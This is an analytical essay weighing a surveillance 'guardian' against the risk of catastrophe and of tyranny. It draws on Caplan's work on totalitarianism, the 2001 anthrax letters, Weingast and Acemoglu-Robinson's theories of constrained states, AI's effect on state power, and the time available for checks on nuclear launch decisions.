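Totalitarian governments have not lasted long so far. The economist Bryan Caplan tried to explain why in *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Some, like Nazi Germany, fell to foreign armies. Others changed when a leader died and the successors no longer wanted to continue totalitarian rule, according to the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, which describes his chapter in its profile *Risks of stable totalitarianism*.

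Caplan argued in a blog post on Econlib (2005) that a totalitarian state survives only if each generation of leaders hands power to successors who still believe in the system. While freer countries exist, the state has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously far behind, but that contact demoralizes the future leaders. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with, so it could shut out foreign ideas completely, and no foreign army could overthrow it. Caplan concluded that the main political danger is movement toward world government, and that the main technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession.

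Caplan put the probability at 5 per cent that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. Spread evenly over the first thousand years, that is about 0.005 per cent a year. When he quoted the estimate on Econlib (2008), he acknowledged how much guesswork was in it. He also wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the risk. But he warned that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the excuse for world government, and that uniting against threats to humanity might be a greater threat than the ones it was meant to stop.

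He argued in part that "moderation and inaction are underrated". His example was that countries that did nothing about poverty often grew rich gradually, while some that declared total war on it starved. This lesson comes from problems that gave governments time to see their mistakes, so it is much less reassuring about a weapon that could devastate civilization on its first use.

People who cannot change their government can sometimes leave it. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* lists the loss of this option under a world government as one of three dangers. It considers stifled diversity and competition more likely but less serious, and global despotism less likely but more serious. 80,000 Hours warned that totalitarians could capture monitoring and enforcement bodies that countries had set up against other global risks. It did not think this particularly likely,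 because a regime trying to make itself permanent would face serious technical problems and resistance from its own citizens and the rest of the world. A regime that already ruled the world would still face the technical problems and its citizens' resistance, but no opposition from outside.

Tabarrok added that a guardian without rivals would hold back more technology than safety requires. New industries make new people rich, and those people want political influence, as European merchants did at the expense of landowners. A guardian that must stay in power for centuries would therefore try to stop society from changing. The world might need the guardian only until defences caught up, but an unchecked guardian would decide for itself when that had happened.

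### Insiders and the guardian's own weapons

In September and October 2001, somebody mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. After seven years, investigators concluded that the attacker was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's laboratory for defence against infectious diseases. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) stated that he had acted alone. Genetic tests had led investigators to a single flask of spores that he had created and maintained. The investigators also cited his unusual hours in the laboratory before each mailing, and said he had a motive because his life's work seemed headed for failure unless something unexpected happened. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

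The FBI had earlier suspected Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the same laboratory. It later excluded him because he never had access to the rooms where Ivins kept the flask.

The genetic evidence against Ivins is weaker than the government first suggested. A National Research Council committee found that science alone could not establish where the spores came from, according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011). The Associated Press (2011) reported the committee's view that the evidence was consistent with the FBI's conclusions "but not as definitive as stated". The FBI had compared the material in the letters with 1,059 samples from 20 laboratories. The committee explained in the National Academies' *Comparison of the Material in the Letters with Samples* that this collection was probably incomplete. The FBI told laboratories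 how to take samples but did not standardize how many spores or cells they sent or what they reported about their stocks' origins. It also asked for two samples of each stock but tested only one.

In 2014 GAO, the audit office of Congress, found the genetic tests in the FBI's anthrax investigation generally sound but said the FBI had lacked a comprehensive approach to validating them. GAO took no position on who was guilty. According to PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation*, the FBI replied that it had not relied on the science alone.

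The case is relevant even if Ivins was innocent. The spores belonged to a strain that other laboratories had obtained, directly or indirectly, from the Army laboratory, so whoever mailed them was using material descended from a stock the government kept for biological defence. According to the National Academies, the government had no systematic record of which laboratories held anthrax in 2001, because federal rules mainly covered transfers between laboratories. The letters killed five people, far short of a catastrophe, but an insider with a contagious germ could kill many more.

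Sandberg and the biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson compared amateurs, insiders and governments in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020). In their model, an attacker has to complete a series of steps to turn an intention into a biological event, and a powerful actor has a better chance at each step. Weak actors are far more numerous, but the most likely perpetrator is still a powerful one, because the weak actors' disadvantage multiplies with each step. As the number of steps falls, weak actors become the more likely perpetrators.

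Some invented numbers show why. Suppose one powerful actor has a 90 per cent chance of completing each step of an attack, and 10,000 weak actors each have a 30 per cent chance. If the attack takes ten steps, the powerful actor succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, while the weak actors together can expect 10,000 × 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.06 successes. If it takes five steps, the powerful actor's chance rises to 59 per cent, but the weak actors together can expect about 24 successes.

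The easy nukes in Bostrom's thought experiment take very few steps to make, so the danger there comes mostly from ordinary people. As long as biological weapons remain hard to make, the model gives more reason to watch governments and their laboratories. But it assumes the actors already intend to attack, so it does not show how often a government would want to.

A strong guardian might also want more of these weapons. Bostrom suggested that a global authority could keep a nuclear arsenal in case a country tried to break away. Tabarrok argued that such an authority would go further, looking for new black balls to stay ahead of its subjects while stopping anyone else from developing defences. He may have overstated this, since arms races have driven much of the past work on such weapons and a world government would not be in one. He objected mainly to a global surveillance state, and allowed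 that closer policing of particular technologies could reduce risk, as agreements and monitoring have done for nuclear weapons.

### Comparing the risks

Someone choosing between these dangers has to weigh the chance of catastrophe against the chance of tyranny. The annual probabilities below are illustrative guesses that no study supports.

- With no guardian, the risk of catastrophe is 0.5 per cent.
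- An unchecked guardian cuts that to 0.1 per cent but adds a 0.2 per cent risk of permanent tyranny.
- A checked guardian leaves a 0.2 per cent risk of catastrophe and adds a 0.05 per cent risk of permanent tyranny.

An annual risk of 0.5 per cent amounts to a 39 per cent risk over a century, 0.2 per cent to 18 per cent, and 0.05 per cent to 5 per cent.

If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1 and permanent tyranny as a loss of *k*, the expected annual loss is 0.5% of a catastrophe with no guardian, (0.1 + 0.2*k*)% with an unchecked guardian, and (0.2 + 0.05*k*)% with a checked one.

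| How bad tyranny is (*k*) | No guardian | Unchecked | Checked | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.225 | Unchecked |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.25 | Checked |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 | Checked |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.7 | No guardian |

The unchecked guardian is best if tyranny is less than two-thirds as bad as a catastrophe. The checked guardian is best if tyranny is between two-thirds and six times as bad, and having no guardian is best beyond that. An unchecked guardian becomes worse than none once tyranny is twice as bad as a catastrophe.

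The value of *k* depends heavily on what "catastrophe" means. If it means human extinction, many people would put *k* below 1, since people under a tyranny are still alive and may have some hope of change. If it means the death of 15 per cent of humanity, the survivors could rebuild within a few generations, while a permanent tyranny would harm every later generation. Bostrom's low threshold for devastation makes his hypothesis easier to satisfy, but it also makes tyranny look worse by comparison.

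The result also depends on each guess. Each row of the next table halves or doubles one guess, in the direction that makes the checked guardian less attractive.

| Changed guess | Unchecked is best | Checked is best | No guardian is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *k* below 0.67 | 0.67 to 6 | above 6 |
| Catastrophe risk with no guardian is 0.25% | below 0.67 | 0.67 to 1 | above 1 |
| Unchecked guardian leaves 0.05% catastrophe risk | below 1 | 1 to 6 | above 6 |
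| Unchecked guardian adds 0.1% tyranny risk | below 2 | 2 to 6 | above 6 |
| Checked guardian leaves 0.4% catastrophe risk | below 2 | never | above 2 |
| Checked guardian adds 0.1% tyranny risk | below 1 | 1 to 3 | above 3 |

The most important guess is how much protection the checked guardian gives. If checks slow it down so much that it leaves a 0.4 per cent risk of catastrophe, it is never the single best choice, whatever *k* is. A supporter of checks therefore has to show that a checked guardian can still stop most attacks.

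Other changes favour the checked guardian. Tabarrok's argument would suggest that an unchecked guardian's own weapons and insiders add to the risk of catastrophe. If they add 0.1 percentage points, the risk under the unchecked guardian rises to 0.2 per cent, the same as under the checked one. The unchecked guardian then offers no extra protection against catastrophe to offset its higher risk of tyranny.

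Caplan's 5 per cent cannot simply replace the guesses about tyranny, because it covers every way the next thousand years might go, including those in which nobody builds a guardian. The comparison requires an estimate of how much a particular guardian would add to the risk, and his overall figure does not separate that out.

### Starting in calm or in panic

Bostrom gave a reason to doubt the comparison's assumption that a world with no guardian has no risk of tyranny. If nobody prepares, a government may hurriedly build a surveillance system after the first disaster, with worse intentions and fewer safeguards than a careful project would have. A careful project begun in "comparative calm" might pre-empt that system and so reduce the overall risk of totalitarianism. He added that even if the careful project increased the risk, its protection against catastrophe might be worth it.

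In the example, suppose that the world without a guardian has a 0.05 per cent annual risk of tyranny because of the chance of a panicked project. The expected loss without a guardian becomes 0.5 + 0.05*k*, always higher than the checked guardian's 0.2 + 0.05*k*. Doing nothing is then never the best choice, however bad tyranny is.

The reply works only if the careful project replaces the panicked one. A frightened government could instead take over the careful system and remove its safeguards. Bostrom quoted the writer Julian Sanchez's warning that home cameras would be hard to dismantle and dangerous in the wrong hands, even if officials used them only with a warrant for many years. Bostrom conceded that building a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" carries a risk even if nobody means to turn the key. He gave no historical case in which a careful surveillance program had prevented a worse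 one.

Congress relaxed the intelligence warrant rules after 11 September, which fits his worry that governments loosen checks when they are afraid. But it also shows that rules written in calmer times may not survive an attack. Bostrom himself thought that without clear evidence of danger, the will to take strong preventive action "may never materialize", so a government that wants to build a guardian carefully would have to persuade voters before they had seen a disaster.

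## Whether a state can be strong and constrained at once

Voters who approve a guardian in advance need some assurance that its limits will still hold once it is powerful. Economists and political scientists have studied a similar problem, in which a government's power to tax puts property at risk. Weingast recast Lincoln's question in these terms in 1995. He wrote that a government able to protect property can also confiscate it, and called this the fundamental political dilemma of an economic system.

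### Promises a ruler will want to keep

The difficulty is that a ruler's incentives change once farmers have planted. Before planting, he gains by promising low taxes, because the promise encourages farmers to plant more. Once the crop is in the ground, he gains more by seizing it. Farmers who expect this will plant less, and both sides end up poorer than if he could have bound himself to his promise. Economists call a promise a credible commitment if the person who made it will still want to keep it when the time comes. Writing the promise into law is not enough, since a government that can seize the crop can usually ignore the law.

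A guardian that promises to use its cameras only against bomb-makers faces the same temptation once the cameras are running. But the public has little to withhold from a guardian it distrusts, whereas farmers who distrust the ruler can plant less and so reduce his revenue.

Weingast's answer was market-preserving federalism. Regional governments hold the main authority over their own economies, live within their own revenues and trade in a common market. The national government keeps that market open but cannot change the division of authority on its own. A region that taxes too heavily then loses firms and workers to its neighbors. Weingast (1992) made an earlier version of the argument in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, crediting federalism with much of England's economic rise in the eighteenth century and America's in the nineteenth and twentieth. He also thought China's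 reforms had gone better than those of the former Soviet Union partly because China's had a better political basis. China is an awkward example for anyone worried about a guardian's power, because its regions competed for investment while its citizens gained no elections or courts that could restrain the police.

Competition between regions also does little to restrain the national government, which could take back the powers it has given up unless something else makes it respect the division of powers.

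### When citizens resist together

Weingast (1997) argued in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* that citizens themselves restrain the state, provided they can act together. In his game, a ruler can exploit one of two groups of citizens, and he stays in power unless both resist.

Suppose, for illustration, that the ruler tries to take 3 units of payoff from A. Each group that resists loses 1 unit. If both groups resist, the ruler gets nothing and loses office.

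| | B stays out | B resists |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives in** | A loses 3, B loses 0 | A loses 3, B loses 1 |
| **A resists** | A loses 4, B loses 0 | A loses 1, B loses 1 |

B does better by staying out, whatever A does. A expects no help, and resisting alone would raise its loss from 3 to 4, so it gives in. The ruler takes the money and keeps his office, even though the two groups together could have stopped him.

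If the game repeats, B has a reason to help. Suppose helping once deters the ruler from then on. If B stays out, the groups never cooperate again, and the ruler picks a victim by coin toss every period. Staying out leaves B better off by 1 now but worse off by 1.5 on average in each later period. Let *d* be the weight B gives to each period relative to the one before it. B should help if 1 < 1.5*d*/(1 − *d*), or when *d* is above 0.4.

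The ruler can undermine this cooperation by favoring B. With *d* at 0.9, B gains by helping A only if it expects to be the victim in more than one period in 27, or about 4 per cent. If B thinks its risk is lower, or if it gets a share of what the ruler takes, the ruler can exploit A indefinitely. When a guardian watches small groups, most citizens would probably put their own risk well below 4 per cent.

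The groups also have to agree on what counts as abuse. If A regards a new tax as theft and B regards it as fair, A will resist alone and fail. Weingast thought citizens would find it hard to resolve such differences without some central device. A constitution or a pact between leaders can resolve them by specifying in advance which acts both groups should resist. The ruler then keeps to those limits out of self-interest.

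Weingast applied the idea to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Whigs and Tories, long enemies, joined against James II. The settlement listed things a king could not do, such as keeping an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. Both parties could see whether there was such an army, and both had already agreed to forbid it. A rule that a guardian may search people only when the threat is serious would work less well, because citizens would disagree about what is serious and might never learn of the search. Weingast's argument supports limits that are simple and visible, such as a maximum number of days in detention without charge.

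### How a weak ruler does harm

Weingast's dilemma concerns a state with too much power, but the economist Daron Acemoglu built a model in which too little power does as much damage. In *Politics and Economics in Weak and Strong States* (Acemoglu 2005), a selfish ruler collects taxes and spends them on himself or on public goods, such as roads and courts, that make citizens more productive. Citizens can hide income from the tax collector, but they lose a fraction δ of whatever they hide. The ruler therefore sets the tax rate at δ, since everyone would hide their income at any higher rate. A state with a high δ is economically strong because its citizens have poor ways of escaping taxes.

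If δ is close to 1, citizens stop working, because the ruler takes nearly everything. If it is close to 0, the ruler stops building roads, because he would collect almost nothing from the trade they bring. Output falls to zero at both extremes and is highest at

δ* = α / (φ(1 − α) + α)

where α measures how much public goods matter for production and φ measures how quickly the returns to the ruler's spending diminish. If α is ½ and φ is 2, for example, output is proportional to δ(1 − δ)², and the best tax rate is one-third. At a rate of 5 per cent, output is about 30 per cent of its maximum, and at 90 per cent it is about 6 per cent. The ruler would prefer a rate of 50 per cent and the citizens 25 per cent, so neither would choose the rate that produces the most.

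Acemoglu got a similar result in a model where citizens can replace the ruler, though how hard this is varies from period to period. The ruler overtaxes when he is very hard to replace, but when he is very easy to replace, he has little reason to build roads that will mostly benefit his successor. A guardian could have the same problem, since officials who expect to lose their jobs within a year have little reason to start a disease-monitoring network that takes ten years to build.

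But both results assume that people respond only to present conditions, not to the ruler's past behavior. Acemoglu then dropped that assumption and found a better outcome, which he called a "consensually-strong state", where the ruler can have great capacity but little freedom to misuse it. Citizens tolerate high taxes as long as the ruler spends enough of the money on public goods, and they try to remove him if he doesn't. Under this arrangement, making him easier to remove leads to more investment in public goods, because he gains less by cheating.

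This arrangement requires patience on both sides. In the simplest version, citizens can remove the ruler without loss to themselves with probability λ in each period, and otherwise cannot remove him at all. The arrangement is certainly possible if everyone values the next period at least (√(1 + 4λ) − 1)/(2λ) times as much as the present one. This threshold is 0.62 if citizens can always remove the ruler and 0.92 if they can do so only one time in ten.

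Some evidence supports this picture. In data from the 1990s, countries with tighter constraints on their executives collected more central government revenue as a share of GDP. This counts against the idea that constraints make a state weak, but it doesn't show that they make it strong, since rich countries tend to have both tight constraints and high revenue. Acemoglu also mentioned South Korea under General Park, which industrialized with few formal checks on the state. Even in the model, a society may not reach the good arrangement, which depends on citizens and rulers trusting each other to keep to it.

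The larger problem is that citizens can see whether a ruler has built roads, but they cannot easily see whether a guardian has prevented a catastrophe. A year without an attack may result from good work or from luck. Citizens who cannot tell the difference may keep a guardian that neglects its job or dismiss one that does it well.

### The narrow corridor

Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson developed the idea of balance in their 2019 book *The Narrow Corridor*. They took the word Leviathan, the name of a biblical monster, from Thomas Hobbes, who used it for a state strong enough to stop its subjects from fighting each other. An absent Leviathan is too weak to keep order, and a despotic Leviathan dominates society. A shackled Leviathan is powerful, but an equally powerful society holds it to account. Liberty survives only in the corridor between the absent and despotic kinds.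 Stabroek News' *Democracy on a knife-edge* (2019) illustrated the choice outside the corridor with a conversation in a refugee camp. A man complains that his government steals from the living and the dead, and a shopkeeper thanks God that where he lives people only steal from each other.

A society stays in the corridor because the state and its citizens keep responding to each other. As the state gains power, citizens organize to control it, and as they organize they demand more from it, which makes it grow again. Acemoglu and Robinson called this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that it takes all the running she can do to stay in the same place. Mann had used the name earlier to make a different point. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that liberty depends more on this continuing contest than on any cleverly designed constitution.

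A year before the book, Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) published a formal version, *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States*, which models a contest between the elite who control the state and everyone else. In each period, both sides invest in their strength, which otherwise wears away. They then divide the country's output according to each side's chance of winning a fight, which depends on the gap between their strengths and on luck. A side whose strength has fallen below a certain level must invest extra to rebuild, for example because it has to set up new organizations.

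The state and society have the most reason to invest in strength when they are evenly matched. Suppose strength runs from 0 to 1 and luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. If both sides are at 0.5, an extra 0.1 raises either side's chance of winning from 50 to 63 per cent. If the state is at 0.8 and society at 0.2, an extra 0.1 raises society's chance from about 2 to 5 per cent, and the state's from about 98 to 99. Society stops investing because it can gain so little, and the state then invests less because it no longer has a serious rival.

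The model therefore has three stable outcomes, and the starting balance between the two sides determines which one a country reaches. If society starts far ahead, the state stays weak. If the state starts far ahead, it becomes despotic but builds only moderate capacity. If the two start close together, both keep investing, and the state ends up with more capacity than a despotic one. Acemoglu and Robinson called this outcome the inclusive state, which corresponds to the shackled Leviathan in their book.

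Strengthening the state may therefore move a lawless country into the corridor but push a country already there toward despotism. The effect of a new surveillance power would depend on how well organized society was when the government acquired it.

The theory's main historical examples are Switzerland, Montenegro and Prussia, which had much in common. Switzerland and Montenegro were both mountainous, Christian and full of herders, with a history of feuding. The Swiss cantons made a pact in 1291 that was partly directed against feuds, and their communes and cities eventually built a capable state from the bottom up. In Montenegro the ruling bishop could not coerce the clans, and blood feuds remained common into the nineteenth century. Prussia shared Switzerland's Germanic roots and its place in the Holy Roman Empire, but an absolute monarchy and its landowners dominated the peasants and built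 a militarized state. England also fits the theory, because much of its state grew out of local demand. By 1700 it had about 50,000 parish officers, or around 5 per cent of adult men, and the Elizabethan poor laws started in Norwich.

These cases show how the theory could work, but Acemoglu and Robinson chose them knowing how each had turned out. *The Narrow Corridor* has no independent measure of how strong a society was before its state developed. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) tried to supply one by having language models score the power of state and society in different countries over time. In those scores, Britain stayed inside the corridor, while China left it after 1949 and Iran after 1979. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which the book treats as an absent Leviathan, ended at about 3.2 for both state and society.

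Colombia fitted less well. It is the book's example of a paper Leviathan, a state with the outward form of a government but little capacity. The models scored it 5.7 for the state and 6.4 for society in 2019, closer to the corridor than the book suggests. The agreement on the other countries is weak support for the theory, since the models were probably trained on the book and many discussions of it. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* also has a doubtful chronology. It describes Congolese state power rising under Mobutu and then collapsing around independence in 1960, but Mobutu did not take full control until 1965.

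### Disputes over the theory

In *Somewhere in the Middle You Can Survive*, the economist Avinash Dixit (2021) admired the range of Acemoglu and Robinson's book but thought it left many questions open. He wanted them to break up "state" and "society" into their parts and to address examples that contradict their thesis. The first request matters a great deal for a guardian because a society can be strong as a whole and still fail to protect a minority, as Weingast's game shows, and one part of a state can restrain another, as the Senate eventually did with the FBI. The formal model leaves out both possibilities because it treats the state and society each as a single player.

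In the model, the state's power to get things done is also the same thing as its power over society, so a government that builds better disease monitoring becomes more likely to win a fight with its citizens. This rules out by assumption a guardian with more capacity but no more discretion, which is what defenders of checks want. The model can show that such a guardian needs a strong society to watch it, but not whether a warrant requirement or an independent court could provide some of that oversight.

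Some historians doubt that too much state power was the usual problem. Irigoin and Grafe (2012), in *Bounded Leviathan*, argued that European states before 1800 faced one of two challenges. Subjects needed protection from rulers who already used a lot of coercion, as Weingast and the economist Douglass North had argued about England. Where rulers used very little, as in Spain, the difficulty was getting different parts of the country to act together. More coercion would have helped Spain's government raise revenue, but strong legal protections kept the king from using it. This left the country poorly integrated, and Irigoin and Grafe used the development of its financial markets to show that poor integration seriously harmed its people.

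Spain is evidence against the view that legal limits always do more good than harm. It is weaker evidence against the idea of the corridor, since a country can also leave the corridor when its state is too weak. But it shows that a check can prevent a government from acquiring capacity that would benefit nearly everyone, as supporters of a strong guardian fear.

In *Credible Enforcement before Credible Commitment* (2013), the political scientists Michelle D'Arcy and Marina Nistotskaya went further and argued that a state has to build capacity before it is constrained. Their example is a group of towns that agree to stop dumping waste in their rivers. Nobody can watch people in the other towns, so everyone is tempted to cheat, and the towns need a sheriff. But people will obey only if they believe the sheriff can catch cheats. A new state cannot yet do that, so its subjects have no reason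 to support it. It has to acquire, against their will, the "eyes" to see everyone and the "teeth" to punish them. If voters can restrain it before then, they will keep it weak.

Their two cases are Sweden, whose state could monitor and punish its people long before it held popular elections, and Ireland, which became democratic while its state was still weak. Two cases cannot establish a general rule, and Ireland became a stable and prosperous democracy despite that early weakness. Sweden is also an imperfect example of capacity without constraint, because its peasants had their own chamber in parliament for centuries before most of them could vote in modern elections.

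In the corridor model, by contrast, building the state first is dangerous, because if the state starts far ahead, society stops trying to catch up and no one is left to add the constraints. The two theories could both be right if Sweden's peasants were organized enough to stay close behind the state. In that case, building a guardian first and constraining it later would be safe only if the public could already resist it. A guardian with complete surveillance could also stop people from organizing, which early modern kings could do only in part.

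### A guardian for the whole world

The theories discussed so far are about states with neighbors. A guardian for the whole world would have no neighbors, which would weaken the restraints in different ways.

Market-preserving federalism would still restrain the member countries of a world federation. They could keep control of most laws and give the guardian authority only over a few dangers, such as nuclear material and engineered germs. People could leave a badly run country for a better one, but they could not leave the guardian's jurisdiction.

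The member states would have to restrain the guardian together, as the two groups do in Weingast's game. This gets harder as the number of states grows. If each independently has a 90 per cent chance of joining the resistance, two will both join 81 per cent of the time, but twenty will all join only 12 per cent of the time. A handful of powerful states might be enough, though the guardian could then protect itself by keeping one or two of them content. Each member would also prefer to let the others pay for the guardian. To collect contributions, the guardian would need some power to compel its members, which would also make it harder for them to resist.

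Acemoglu's consensually strong state depends on citizens being able to replace the ruler with someone equally capable. Even without rival states, a world assembly could dismiss the guardian's director and appoint another. Replacing the whole organization would be much harder if no one else had the sensors, trained staff and data to do its job. The assembly might then tolerate serious abuses to avoid even a month without protection.

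The Red Queen effect depends on an organized society, and the world probably lacks one. There are international churches, charities and campaigns, but no global parties or unions that could call a general strike. In the formal model, a powerful guardian facing a society this weak would become despotic.

On the other hand, the guardian might create its own opposition. *The Political Agenda Effect and State Centralization* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2016) argues that creating a central state leads citizens of different regions and ethnic groups to coordinate, because they now have a common government to make demands on, and that some elites foresee this and prefer not to centralize. By the same reasoning, a world guardian would give people in Lagos and Lima a shared reason to organize. But they might not have time to do so, since a surveillance network could spread across the world in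 a few years, whereas English society had centuries to grow along with its state.

Drafting a good constitution for the guardian would help less than it might seem. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), which Weingast wrote with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, criticized social scientists for equating law with a stable government that can enforce its rules. Two decades of attempts to build the rule of law in poor and transition countries had largely failed, and international legal order was still hard to establish. If experts cannot reliably create lawful government in one country, with many working examples to copy, they have little reason to be confident that they could do it for the whole world in a single attempt.

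### Advanced AI and the balance of power

Society can constrain the state partly because the state needs people to pay taxes, work, and carry out orders that they might refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. If AI replaced people in many of the jobs that keep a state running, every government could depend less on its citizens, as oil states do now.

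In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) applied the corridor to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds people at all decision-making tasks. They cited research suggesting that factory employment had made democracy more likely by making mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. On this account, technology had helped set the balance before, and they thought AGI could upset it in either direction.

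AI could strengthen the state by making surveillance cheap enough to enforce every law perfectly, including laws that people tolerate only because officers use their judgment. Bullock and colleagues gave the example of Tesla's self-driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll through stop signs at empty junctions. American regulators had it recalled in 2022, although human drivers regularly do the same. Automating the work of officials could also leave decisions to very few people.

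But AGI could also weaken the state if individuals and private groups adopt it faster than governments do. Private users could use it to create false identities, hide money in complicated financial structures or coordinate an insurgency. Billions of AI agents acting for their users might also produce more activity than officials could monitor. Digital payments have already made ordinary transactions easier to trace, but cryptocurrencies have created new ways to launder money.

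Bullock and colleagues recommended technologies that protect privacy, human oversight of automated agencies and new ways for citizens to take part in government. They did not estimate which danger is more likely, and their recommendations are too general to show how much they would reduce either one. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes judging AI policies by whether they move a society toward both stability and opportunity, which it compares to staying in the corridor. In the corridor model, though, the same policy can help a country with a weak state and harm one with a strong state, so governments could not simply copy each other's rules.

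The change may also be modest. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes one possible outcome in which technical bottlenecks slow progress, competitors soon catch up with whoever builds AGI first, and existing governments cope. In that case, no government or company would be without rivals.

Both dangers that Bullock and colleagues described could occur in the same country. A government might learn almost everything about ordinary people, who have no reason to hide, while a few capable plotters used AI to avoid detection. Its citizens would then live under a despotic Leviathan that still could not protect them from catastrophe.

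## Warning time and the checks that fit inside it

Even a society strong enough to restrain its guardian can suffer a catastrophe if the restraint takes too long. How long is too long depends on the warning time. Between the first sign that could justify action and the last moment when anyone can stop the harm, the guardian has to detect the sign, judge what it means, get authorization and intervene. If *W* is the warning time and *D*, *J*, *A* and *I* are the times these four steps take, the guardian succeeds only if

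*D* + *J* + *A* + *I* < *W*

A check therefore fits if it takes less than *W* − (*D* + *J* + *I*). Each hour saved on detection gives a judge another hour.

The sum overstates the time needed when some steps can overlap. If police need 30 minutes to drive to a house and a judge needs 20 minutes to read the application, doing both at once takes 30 minutes rather than 50, and the check causes no delay. But a check that usually fits within the warning time may not fit at three in the morning, when the official who has to agree is asleep.

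### How long consent takes

The quickest check is a phone call to a second official. On the morning of 11 September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney authorized fighters to engage a hijacked airliner and then called President George W. Bush to confirm the order. The 9/11 Commission found that the call lasted two minutes.

A meeting takes longer. The closest thing to a cabinet meeting that morning was a White House video conference that included the State, Justice and Defense departments. At about 10:03 its chairman reported that they were asking the president for authority to shoot down aircraft, and confirmation came at 10:25. One man made this decision and the meeting was only told of it, so a cabinet whose members had to agree would probably need more than 22 minutes.

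How long it takes to get a warrant depends mostly on how hard the case is to write up. FBI agents got the criminal warrant for Moussaoui's laptop on the day of the September 11 attacks, but headquarters had thought an intelligence warrant based on the Chechen connection would take months to prepare. If a judge is on call, agents don't have to wait for a court to open, but they still have to set out their grounds. Some laws let them start at once and get approval afterwards.

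Legislatures are even slower. The United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 without approval from Congress, and many Democrats called the attack illegal (Mascaro, 2026, *War powers debate intensifies after Trump orders attack on Iran*). It took until late June, nearly four months, for both chambers to vote to end the war (Murray, 2026, *Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump over his war in Iran*). Opponents presumably spent most of that time looking for a majority, so a Congress that agreed could act much faster. But it has to be in session, and Lincoln's Congress did not meet until almost twelve weeks after Fort Sumter fell.

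### Minutes to decide on a nuclear launch

The American president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. President Truman introduced this rule as a check on his generals, as Dumbacher explains in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations.

A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine closer to the coast might take half as long. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair (2018) described a tighter schedule for some situations, with a briefing as short as 30 seconds and six minutes or less for the decision. U.S.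 land-based missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the order. With a 30-second briefing, these steps take up to 11½ minutes, leaving as little as 3½ minutes of a submarine missile's 15-minute flight to detect it, assess it and get the president on the line.

A separate two-minute call to a second official would use up more than half of the remaining time. An official already on the line who had heard the same briefing could answer in seconds. Reaching people is the harder problem. Blair reported that in exercises and real incidents over the previous decade, the alert often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none of them joined the call, leaving the president alone with the head of Strategic Command, which is in charge of nuclear forces.

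The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How to Limit the President's Single-handed Authority* (2020) proposes requiring two officials besides the president to agree to any nuclear launch. Each would give a quick yes or no, and either could refuse if the order seemed illegal or unwise, or if the president seemed mentally unfit. The Federal Emergency Management Agency already tracks the people in line to succeed the president and can contact them securely. If it could not quickly reach two of them after a nuclear attack, the president could act with the agreement of one, or alone.

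A larger pool of officials would make that fallback less common. Suppose each official has an 80 per cent chance of answering in time. Two named officials will both answer 64 per cent of the time, but at least two out of six will answer 99.8 per cent of the time. This assumes that the officials become unreachable independently, which would not hold if an attack destroyed Washington or its communications.

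Time is much less of a problem when the president wants to use nuclear weapons first, because he usually chooses the moment. Betts and Waxman (2017), in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, would require the defense secretary to certify that a first-use order really came from the president, and the attorney general to certify that it was legal. The requirement would not apply under enemy attack. They argued that certification would make officers more likely to obey a justified order, since they would have less reason to doubt it. However, the president can fire both officials, whereas he cannot fire the three people next in line for the presidency, whom the Union of Concerned Scientists would prefer.

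A bill from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would go further, allowing first use only after Congress had declared war and specifically authorized it. Blair worried that this might take too long if, for example, a North Korean strike seemed imminent. He also pointed out that once Congress had approved, the president could still make a terrible decision alone later in the same crisis. The Arms Control Association describes a weaker proposal, under which the president would have to consult advisers but could ignore them.

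The war in Iran has renewed this argument. Slovic and McDermott (2026), in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, warned that the war had increased the risk of a president using nuclear weapons unwisely. But Dumbacher thought bills to limit a first strike were unlikely to pass, even though 61 per cent of Americans in a recent poll were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority. Other countries say they do things differently. According to War on the Rocks, a national security website, almost all nuclear states claim to have some form of two-person rule, and many give an important role to a defence minister or military chief, though the details are often unclear.

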